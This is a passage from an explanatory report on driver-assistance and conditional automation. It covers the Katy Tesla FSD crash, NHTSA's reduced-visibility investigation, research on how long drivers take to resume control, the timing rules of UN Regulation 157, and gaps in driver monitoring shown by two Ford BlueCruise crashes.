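- The driver may have wanted only to hurry the system along, and believed that it would still make the turn and brake if necessary. This would be a mode error in the strict sense.
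- The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The lack of any braking fits this explanation as well as it fits recklessness.
- The driver may have lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal.

The driver's account supports the last of these. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that the driver claimed to have "passed out". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, but a person can faint without any of these. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the accelerator was still pressed after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). That would be consistent with the driver either fainting or mistaking the accelerator for the brake.

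The driver's last clear memory of driving was of Highway 6, with FSD on, followed by changing the music and looking at the navigation screen. Video shows the driver finishing a food delivery at about 8:02 p.m., alert and walking normally, and NTSB puts the crash at about 8:03. The driver cannot remember making that delivery, which makes their account of what they believed a minute later unreliable. When they told police that self-driving was on, they may have been honestly inferring it from earlier that evening, when FSD had driven to several deliveries without trouble.

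The statement may have been partly true. NTSB writes that the driver had FSD engaged "at the time of the crash" and also that the driver overrode it. These statements are compatible because an override need not switch the system off. NTSB has not yet explained who or what turned the steering wheel to the right, or what the car displayed during those six seconds. Both affect whether the driver could have known which parts of the driving the system was still doing.

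The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding clears Tesla's software in this crash. That goes further than the NTSB, which has named no probable cause and says all aspects remain under investigation. But the finding does make it unlikely that FSD accelerated towards the house on its own.

Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. As of mid-July, the driver had not entered a plea and was due to be arraigned in August, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family is suing Tesla and the driver, and its lawyers want to examine the crash data themselves. The NTSB took about two years to report on the Ford crashes of early 2024, so it may not publish its conclusions on the Katy crash before 2028.

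### Crediting the system with too much

Drivers can also know which mode the car is in but be wrong about what that mode does. Anyone who expected BlueCruise to stop from 75 mph for a stationary car made this mistake.

A system's name may add to drivers' confusion about what it does. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, interviewers gave the names of Level 2 systems without the brands. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. Most of these drivers had presumably never used the systems, so the result shows what a name suggests to a newcomer.

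A 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to testing cause and effect. In it, 90 people learned about the same real system under one of two invented names, "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist". Those who learned about AutonoDrive were more likely to overestimate what the system could do. However, the researchers also stressed the system's benefits in one introduction and its limits in the other, so the result cannot be attributed to the name alone.

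Experience does not reliably correct the error. IIHS reported in 2022 that 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. If names were the main influence, the share should have been highest among Autopilot users. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, which may affect people's beliefs about who is in charge more than the name does. The three systems also had different kinds of buyers, which may explain some of the difference.

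Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving after regulators and car experts complained that the original was misleading, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). But NHTSA is still asking about the company's other messages. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, lists 15 public statements by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and requires Tesla to say whether each one implied more capability than the system has.

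Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", and when a user asked about texting while driving, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of someone making espresso at the wheel with the seat tilted back. Tesla writes on its website that the system "Drives for You" and states in a footnote in smaller print that the driver must supervise.

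The letter contains questions and does not find that anyone was misled. One question is what Tesla knows about its customers' understanding of FSD in poor visibility, and the answer would be more useful than another survey of names. Still, it is hard to see how a driver who took the posts at face value would know when to step in.

### Poor visibility and no warning

The system's abilities can also shrink during a drive. In a silent failure, the system misses a hazard or stops working properly without issuing a takeover request or any other alarm. Even a driver who understood the system well a minute earlier may not notice the change.

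FSD relies entirely on cameras, which low sun, fog or dust can blind. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software that should recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA sets out the steps from fog or glare coming into view, to the software recognising it, to FSD either carrying on or disengaging. The driver should get an alert in time to take over, and a delay at any step leaves the driver less time.

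NHTSA is investigating whether this detection is defective. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis follows a preliminary evaluation, is more detailed, and can lead to a recall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD is in a fatal crash in reduced visibility |
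| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation on the basis of four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA, now with nine crashes, upgrades the case to EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 numbered requests |
| 12 August 2026 | Most of Tesla's answers fall due |
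| 23 September 2026 | Tesla's last answer falls due |

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. In its July letter, NHTSA added that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to act.

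A Level 2 driver can see fog or a low sun through the windscreen and is responsible for dealing with it, but can't see how well the cameras are working. If FSD has driven through glare many times before, the driver has no particular reason to expect trouble this time, and the lack of an alert seems to confirm that all is well.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that its update to the degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the problem with glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it.

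The nine crashes may also be an undercount. Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Outsiders can check little of Tesla's account. The company claimed confidentiality for one entire reply, so the public file contains only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) in its place. In March 2026, Tesla also asked to keep marked parts of its data on eight reported crashes confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

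NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla made the warning less noticeable. An update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding without cause. Setting the detector's threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that the radar observers faced. NHTSA has asked for that threshold and for Tesla's counts of correct and false detections, which should show how the company balanced the two.

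On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) granted the only extension on record, giving Tesla until 23 September to answer a question about changes that reduced false detections and needless braking. No decision on a recall appears to have followed so far. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD.

### Showing the driver what the car has detected

The software cannot warn the driver about a failure it has not detected. It can still show what it has detected and where it plans to go, so that the driver can spot the mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Awareness to Intent*, using a driving simulator and 48 people aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driver assistance.

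Each person was in one of four groups, which differed in what was overlaid on their view of the road ahead. The first group had no overlay. The second saw coloured boxes around every road user and object the system had detected. The third saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin. The last group saw both the boxes and the path. Half of the conditions were in daylight and half at night.

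Every driver then faced six silent failures, in which the system gave no alarm. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The only clue from the system was a missing box or a green line that ran straight through the hazard.

The boxes improved drivers' self-rated situation awareness the most, and the planned path increased their trust the most. The researchers' statistical models suggest that the displays improved takeovers mainly by raising situation awareness.

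These results are promising but uncertain. Four displays and two lighting conditions make eight groups, with about six people in each if the groups were equal, too few to measure the size of an effect very precisely. Six failures in one experiment would also put participants on guard, whereas a real driver may go months without a dangerous one. The researchers prepared the overlays in advance to match each failure exactly, but a real system might draw a box around something that isn't there, or detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan badly.

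The result on trust could even be a reason not to show the planned path. When the system fails silently, the driver's trust in it needs to drop quickly. Drivers may stop checking a green line that has been right thousands of times.

A more general objection to such displays is that they add to what the driver has to look at. Boxes around every car and traffic light on a busy street could hide the one thing that matters. Noticing that a box is missing is also harder than noticing one that flashes, and it requires the sustained watching that people are bad at. Wang and colleagues left out the system's confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers. Their main findings do not single out the combined display as the best, which suggests that more information is not necessarily better.

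The objection is strongest against displays that draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Tesla already shows detected vehicles on a screen, but in a Model 3 that screen is in the middle of the dashboard, so the driver has to look away from traffic to check it. An overlay on the driver's view of the road avoids this. To reduce the risk of clutter, it could show less, perhaps only which vehicle the car is following and whether the system is steering. Both would have been relevant in several of the crashes described here, but nobody has yet shown that this smaller display works over months of ordinary driving.

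A driver who spots the missing box still has to act on it. In the simulator, the clues to hidden hazards came into view 50 to 70 metres ahead, a distance a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about four to five seconds.

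## How long a driver needs to take back control

The drivers in that simulator had four or five seconds, and they were already looking at the road. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be reading email when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time is how long the driver needs to resume control after the request or the event. The time budget is how long the car takes, after the request, to reach the hazard or the limit of its system. The driver can respond in time only if the takeover time does not exceed the time budget.

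A driver who takes over in time may still drive unsafely, so researchers also assess takeover quality, meaning how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car after resuming control. Common measures include how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked and how much the car weaved in its lane.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver types on a phone. The car detects roadworks it cannot handle and sounds a chime. The driver looks up, puts the phone down, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. They work out what is happening, perhaps a closed lane with a lorry alongside, then decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. These steps overlap, since a person can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening.

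Most experiments measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. Some measure only until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and excluded times measured to these earlier points. They note that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. Much of the variation in takeover time seems to come from understanding the scene and deciding what to do.

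A driver can take over quickly and still swerve into another vehicle. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds' warning took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took 2.89. The drivers with less warning braked and steered more hazardously. A pooled analysis of 51 studies also linked shorter takeover times to harder acceleration and braking, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. This does not prove that reacting quickly causes crashes, because urgent situations make drivers hurry and also make crashes more likely.

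Drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to resume driving. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus found in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) that steering and speed stabilised after 8 to 10 seconds on a simulated city road, although drivers' heart rate and skin conductance took longer. In three other experiments, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In one study, more than five minutes after the takeover, about a quarter of drivers were still straying out of their lane for more than 10 seconds in every minute.

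These figures differ partly because the researchers measured different things, and no single one is right. But even the shortest is longer than the time budget in most experiments, which averages about 6 seconds. Typical drivers would reach the obstacle before their driving had returned to normal.

### What shortens and lengthens takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of this research. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. One of the shortest came from a test in which people only had to brake when a large red stop sign appeared, and the longest came from one in which the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

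To estimate the effect of each factor, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which holds everything else roughly constant.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
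| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Request given, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

The asterisks mark results that rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to regain control when they are holding a device because they have to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted display could be safer.

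They also fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. For the baseline case, a driver doing a visual task with free hands who hears an urgent request, the model predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, giving 2.71 seconds. Having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the prediction is about 3.25 seconds.

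Drivers with a larger time budget use more of it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long takeover time may reflect a driver's choice rather than their ability. Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though reactions slow as people get older. Older drivers may start taking over sooner because they are more cautious.

Wang and Zhou report that drivers in Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's 2017 study took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing critical was happening. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that researchers should publish the full distribution of times, because an average doesn't show how long the slower drivers take to respond.

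Like the larger synthesis, the pooled analysis of 51 studies found that longer time budgets were associated with longer takeover times, by about 1.8% for each extra second. Unlike the larger synthesis, it found that heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones. The best evidence on traffic comes from a 2016 study by Moritz Körber and colleagues, who varied traffic deliberately. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Comparisons between studies can mislead because experiments with heavy traffic may also differ in their roads, warnings and hazards. The disagreement over urgency is harder to resolve, though the two analyses may have defined an urgent request differently.

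### Why an average is the wrong target

A car maker that gives drivers 4 seconds to take over is not being generous, even though the mean takeover time is 2.72 seconds. An illustrative calculation shows why. It assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which most people are fairly quick and a few are very slow, with a median of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the spread is towards the upper end of the range that experiments report.

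The share of drivers who take longer than a time budget *B* is 1 − Φ(ln(*B*/3)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distances are for a car travelling at 31 m/s, about 112 km/h.

| Time budget | Distance covered | Drivers who take longer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s (the mean) | 105 m | 40% |
| 7 s | 217 m | 4.5% |
| 10 s | 310 m | 0.8% |

If drivers were allowed only the mean takeover time, two in five would take back control too late. With 7 seconds, 45 in every 1,000 takeovers would still come too late, and with 10 seconds about 8 would.

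Even these figures are too favourable if there is an obstacle to avoid, because a driver who first touches the brake 3 metres before the obstacle counts as being in time. Stopping from 31 m/s with hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 60 metres, which the car would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking. To stop within a 7-second budget, the driver must therefore start braking within about 5.1 seconds, and in this example 15% of drivers would not.

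A small increase in the typical takeover time also causes a large increase in the share of drivers who take too long. Suppose every driver is holding a phone, which raises takeover times by 26% in the model of Zhang and colleagues. The median increases by less than a second, to 3.8 seconds, but the share of drivers who miss the 7-second budget rises from 4.5% to 11%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar link in real data, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in an experimental condition and its standard deviation. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to widen the spread, and the slowest drivers are delayed most. The mean is thus informative about slow drivers, but it is not a safe time budget. The researchers warn against using their results to set one, because crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A lognormal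 curve fitted to data from alert volunteers would not account for such a driver.

### Choosing a time budget

The budget that researchers have used most often for distracted drivers is 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues list experiments that recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and conclude that no fixed budget suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer, which is time for dealing with the situation after resuming control:

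time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Subtracting observed takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten experiments gives an estimated average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so most of the budget was for what happens after the driver takes over.

The 6-second figure depends heavily on which time budgets researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in their table, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is enough. In the study that tested the widest range, from 3 to 60 seconds, the recommendation was 10 seconds.

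Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, since they can't yet see any reason for it. They hypothesise that outcomes improve as the budget grows, then decline slowly once it is longer than the driver needs. The expected decline concerns comfort and efficiency more than crashes. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. If a car maker has to err, the evidence supports giving too much time rather than too little.

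To adapt the time allowed for a takeover to the driver, the system must predict how long that driver will need before it issues the request. According to Liang and colleagues, the best-tested inputs for this prediction include sensors in the steering wheel and pedals and information about the road and traffic. Cameras that track where the driver is looking are promising but less proven, and estimates of mental state from heart rate and similar signals are less reliable still.

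In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers in a simulator each took over for a pedestrian who walked into the road and for a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Before the request to take over, drivers either did nothing, held a conversation or did a memory exercise by ear. The type of hazard affected their driving much more than the task did, and manoeuvres around the pedestrian were longer and more variable. This suggests that monitoring the driver will not be enough to predict how a takeover will go.

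Distraction may still be harmful. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free, and the earlier research also found little effect from such tasks. The researchers measured the time from the first input until the driver had cleared the hazard, so some of the difference may reflect how long it takes to deal with a person who stops in the road. Still, a system that predicted a single takeover time from the driver's face would miss the effect of the hazard, which is an important part of the problem. *Steering through Time* (2026) defines readiness as the time to the first steering, braking or accelerating input. That measure has the same weakness because it leaves out the harder part, which is dealing with the hazard after that input.

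Better warnings could also prepare the driver earlier. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) considers releasing a scent in the car before an audible reminder, but notes that people have to learn what an unfamiliar scent means before it can prepare them. Zhang and colleagues, however, expect new kinds of signal to speed up takeovers only slightly once a request includes sound or vibration. They would put more effort into training drivers and giving them more time.

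### What Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the main international rules for Level 3 cars on motorways. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

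The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car must issue one depends on the reason:

- For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
- For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event.
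- If a fault means that the system no longer meets the regulation, the car must issue the request immediately.

The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, which fits the evidence that drivers respond slowly to visual signals alone. The car must also switch off any film or game on its own screens, but it cannot do so on a phone the driver is holding.

The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. Within 4 seconds of the start of the request, it must escalate the warning and add something the driver can feel, unless the car is already stationary. If the driver still has not responded, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

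At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. A car that held its speed while waiting for the driver would therefore have to issue its request at least 524 metres before a motorway exit. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 200 metres.

A car may have much less than the 10 seconds to avoid a collision. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about 4 seconds. Stopping from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres. If the car first detects a stationary vehicle at 150 metres, it must start braking within about half a second, which is too soon for any human to take over usefully. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for emergency braking and requires it to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable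 and preventable.

Under Regulation 157, a driver who is slow to take over should normally end up in a car that is stopping, not in a collision. Most takeover experiments differ greatly from this because the driver has to take control and avoid a crash. They are closer to what could happen after a severe failure, when the regulation accepts that the system may no longer meet all its requirements.

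If the driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the wheel, the rules also require the system to confirm that they are attentive before it switches off. It can check that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed towards driving. However, test-track experiments by Trent Victor and colleagues showed that looking at the road is weak evidence of understanding. When the system switches off, it must not automatically switch to partial automation. This prevents some of the mode errors that occur when only part of a system switches off, but it also means the driver takes over steering and speed at the same time. To ease the change, the regulation allows the car to provide some steering support and reduce it gradually.

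The car must also check beforehand that the driver is available. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the seat belt triggers a request to take over. Otherwise, the system needs at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or use of the controls. Without them, it warns the driver for at most 15 seconds before issuing a request. In the slowest case the rules allow, someone could fall asleep 45 seconds before the request begins. The danger is reduced because the system is still driving during that time, but a sleeping driver is unlikely to be ready 10 seconds after the request begins.

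On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems in general, which takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It is broader than Regulation 157 and will exist alongside it. China led the drafting of its core contents. In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry said that the country's own mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 would also strengthen user training to prevent misuse. Training is a sensible priority because a single earlier takeover makes drivers about a second faster, although nobody knows how much of that gain remains after six months without a takeover request.

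### How well the experiments represent real drivers

Almost all the evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, so they may respond less urgently than on a road. Zhang and colleagues think simulators probably show correctly which conditions slow people down, but may give inaccurate takeover times.

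Other weaknesses make drivers look faster than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition and would have expected another takeover after the first. The averages leave out participants who never responded. The meta-analysis could not account for drowsiness or the length of the automated drive, because many papers did not report them. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* notes that long automated drives can make people sleepier and less engaged, especially on monotonous roads. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers performed equally well after 5 and 20 minutes of automation, although their eyes returned to the road more slowly after 20. Both periods are much shorter than a motorway journey of several hours.

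Liang and colleagues cite data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers on real roads, which took 1.14 seconds on average, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They take these seemingly much faster takeovers as evidence that real cars and simulators give different results, but the drivers differed too. Those on real roads were probably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been watching a film would take over.

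Wang and Zhou recorded takeovers in ordinary driving, but with partial automation, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road and there was usually no takeover request from which to measure their response time. Researchers have also staged takeover requests on real roads and test tracks, but with small samples and scripted events.

Researchers still lack a large set of data on real takeovers by owners of Level 3 cars who were doing something else at the time. Few people bought such cars, and carmakers are now retreating from Level 3 in Europe, so the best chance of collecting this data may be in China. Regulation 157 requires cars to record each takeover request, its cause and the driver's response, but the timestamps need only be accurate to within one second. That is accurate enough to show whether a driver ignored a request for half a minute, but too coarse to measure a takeover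 that lasts 3 seconds.

### The case for and against Level 3

The best argument for Level 3 is that drivers don't have to keep watching a car when they rarely need to intervene. They can openly do something else, and the system has to handle sudden hazards itself. The manufacturer is also liable while the system is driving, which matches responsibility to control.

Critics reply that the car will hand back control when driving is hardest. The regulation's own examples are bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings. The driver will not have been following the road and may be out of practice. Bainbridge made the same point about factory operators in 1983. Ten seconds is long enough for most alert volunteers to take over, but some drivers will need longer, and almost all will drive worse than usual for a while afterwards. Gruden and colleagues cite two groups of researchers who concluded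 that in some situations the car should stop without trying to hand over control.

A car that can drive safely for another 10 seconds and then stop by itself hardly needs a person as an emergency backup. If the car cannot do this, the evidence on takeover times suggests that the person will often respond too late. On this view, Level 3 automation is safe only to the extent that it resembles driverless operation (Level 4).

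That objection is right about emergencies, but a driver can still help the rest of the time. Someone who takes over at the roadworks keeps the car from stopping on the motorway, where it would put other people at risk. The driver does not need to be fast to do this, provided nothing terrible happens if they respond after 15 seconds or not at all.

Speed greatly affects how well a Level 3 car meets that condition. In a traffic jam at 60 km/h, the car needs about 35 metres to stop gently, and the surrounding traffic is slow too. At 130 km/h it needs more than four times that distance, and stopping in a live lane could be deadly. The case for Level 3 is therefore strongest in slow motorway traffic, the use for which it was first sold, although few customers wanted to pay for that version.

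At higher speeds, the safety case depends on what the car does when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request and on how rarely a severe failure cuts the 10-second warning short. Takeover experiments cannot measure either. They can show that a design is unsafe if it needs an ordinary driver to take over safely within 3 or 4 seconds, and neither simulator nor road data gives reason to expect that drivers can.

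Deciding who is to blame for a crash is harder than solving the engineering problems. Liang and colleagues point out that if the time budget was short, the driver can argue that the manufacturer left no safe way to take over. If it was very long, the manufacturer can call the driver negligent, and the driver can answer that they had learned from such early warnings not to hurry.

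## Cameras and alerts that keep the driver watching

Partial automation (Level 2) has no time budget for taking over, because the driver should already be watching the road. Carmakers try to keep the driver watching with a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software, usually including a cabin camera, to judge whether the driver is attentive and issue alerts. No sensor in a car measures attention directly, so the software infers it from the driver's hands or eyes.

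### Sensing the hands and the eyes

The older method measures torque, the slight twist that a hand puts on the steering wheel. If the car detects none for a set time, it tells the driver to hold the wheel. A twist shows little more than that a hand was on the wheel a moment ago. In the first fatal US crash with partial automation, at Williston, Florida, in May 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, but the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. A driver who died in Mountain View, California, in 2018 had been playing a game on a phone with Autopilot on. Some drivers also fool the torque sensors. In 2017 the NTSB began asking six carmakers for a better method, and it now rates the responses of five as acceptable.

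Torque is no help at all in a car sold for hands-free driving, so those cars use a camera. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E it sits on top of the steering column and follows the driver's head and eyes. The software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. When the gaze leaves it, a timer starts:

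- After 5 seconds the driver gets an alert. It is a message alone if the driver is looking at the instruments, where the message appears, and a message with a chime if they are looking anywhere else.
- If the first alert was only a message, the chime follows 3 seconds later.
- If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
- In the end the car brakes, either to 10 km/h or to a stop.

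Some carmakers add a lockout, which keeps the driver from switching the system on again for the rest of the drive or longer.

Ford designed this camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on irregularities in the driver's steering, so it cannot work while the car is steering. That is perhaps when a driver is most likely to nod off.

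### San Antonio: one second of road in the last five

The Ford driver in the San Antonio crash, a 44-year-old man, was driving home to Houston and following directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and knew the system. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the stopped Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at 74.7 mph. The car that swerved around the Honda did not block his view, since NTSB puts the Ford at least 5 seconds behind that car.

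The monitoring system alerted the driver twice in the last half-minute, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Each alert meant he had been looking away for at least 5 seconds straight. The camera module recorded where he looked in the final 5 seconds. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start of the glance |
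|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, but the software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Any look at the windscreen lasting 0.2 seconds, a single sensor reading, reset the software's 5-second timer. Each of his looks at the screen lasted less than 2 seconds, the longest single glance that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend. The danger came from the repeated glances, and nothing in the car was adding them up. Under this rule, a driver could look away for well over 90% of a journey without ever hearing a chime.

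A 0.4-second glance at the road is too short to be much help in spotting a stopped car. From behind, a stopped car looks much like a moving one, and at night on an empty motorway the main clue that it has stopped is that it grows larger, which takes time to notice. In a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds from a collision. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none crashed.

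The alert 8 seconds before the impact is the strongest evidence here against relying on alerts. The Honda was then about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but within 3 seconds he was looking at the screen again. He later told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He also told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

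### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the windscreen

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman driving another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. The Elantra driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

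Her record differs from the one in San Antonio. She switched to hands-free driving 86 seconds before the crash. The car alerted her once for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash, and the system recorded her eyes on the road three seconds later. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the camera placed her gaze on the windscreen, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence.

The camera also took one still picture, 2 seconds before the impact. It shows her upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the wheel. The edge of a dark rectangular object that resembles a phone is visible in her left hand.

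Investigators tested whether the system would have noticed her looking at a phone held there. In November 2024 they sat a man of similar height in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, positioned him to match the picture, and watched the software's output live. He looked in turn at markers on the windscreen, markers just below it, and a phone held between his face and the road.

| What he looked at | Zone the software recorded |
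|---|---|
| Markers on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments (once switching between instruments and windscreen) |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone, held upright or sideways | Windscreen |

The camera located his gaze quite accurately, but it could not detect whether his eyes were focused on the road or on something between him and the road. Because it faces the driver from the steering column, it also could not detect an object above the wheel that blocked his view.

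This was a small test, with one man in one stationary car, and he was three inches taller than the driver. It shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, which is a design fault whether or not she did. NTSB calls phone use only "likely" because her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash and the agency never got access to the phone itself.

### Looking and attending

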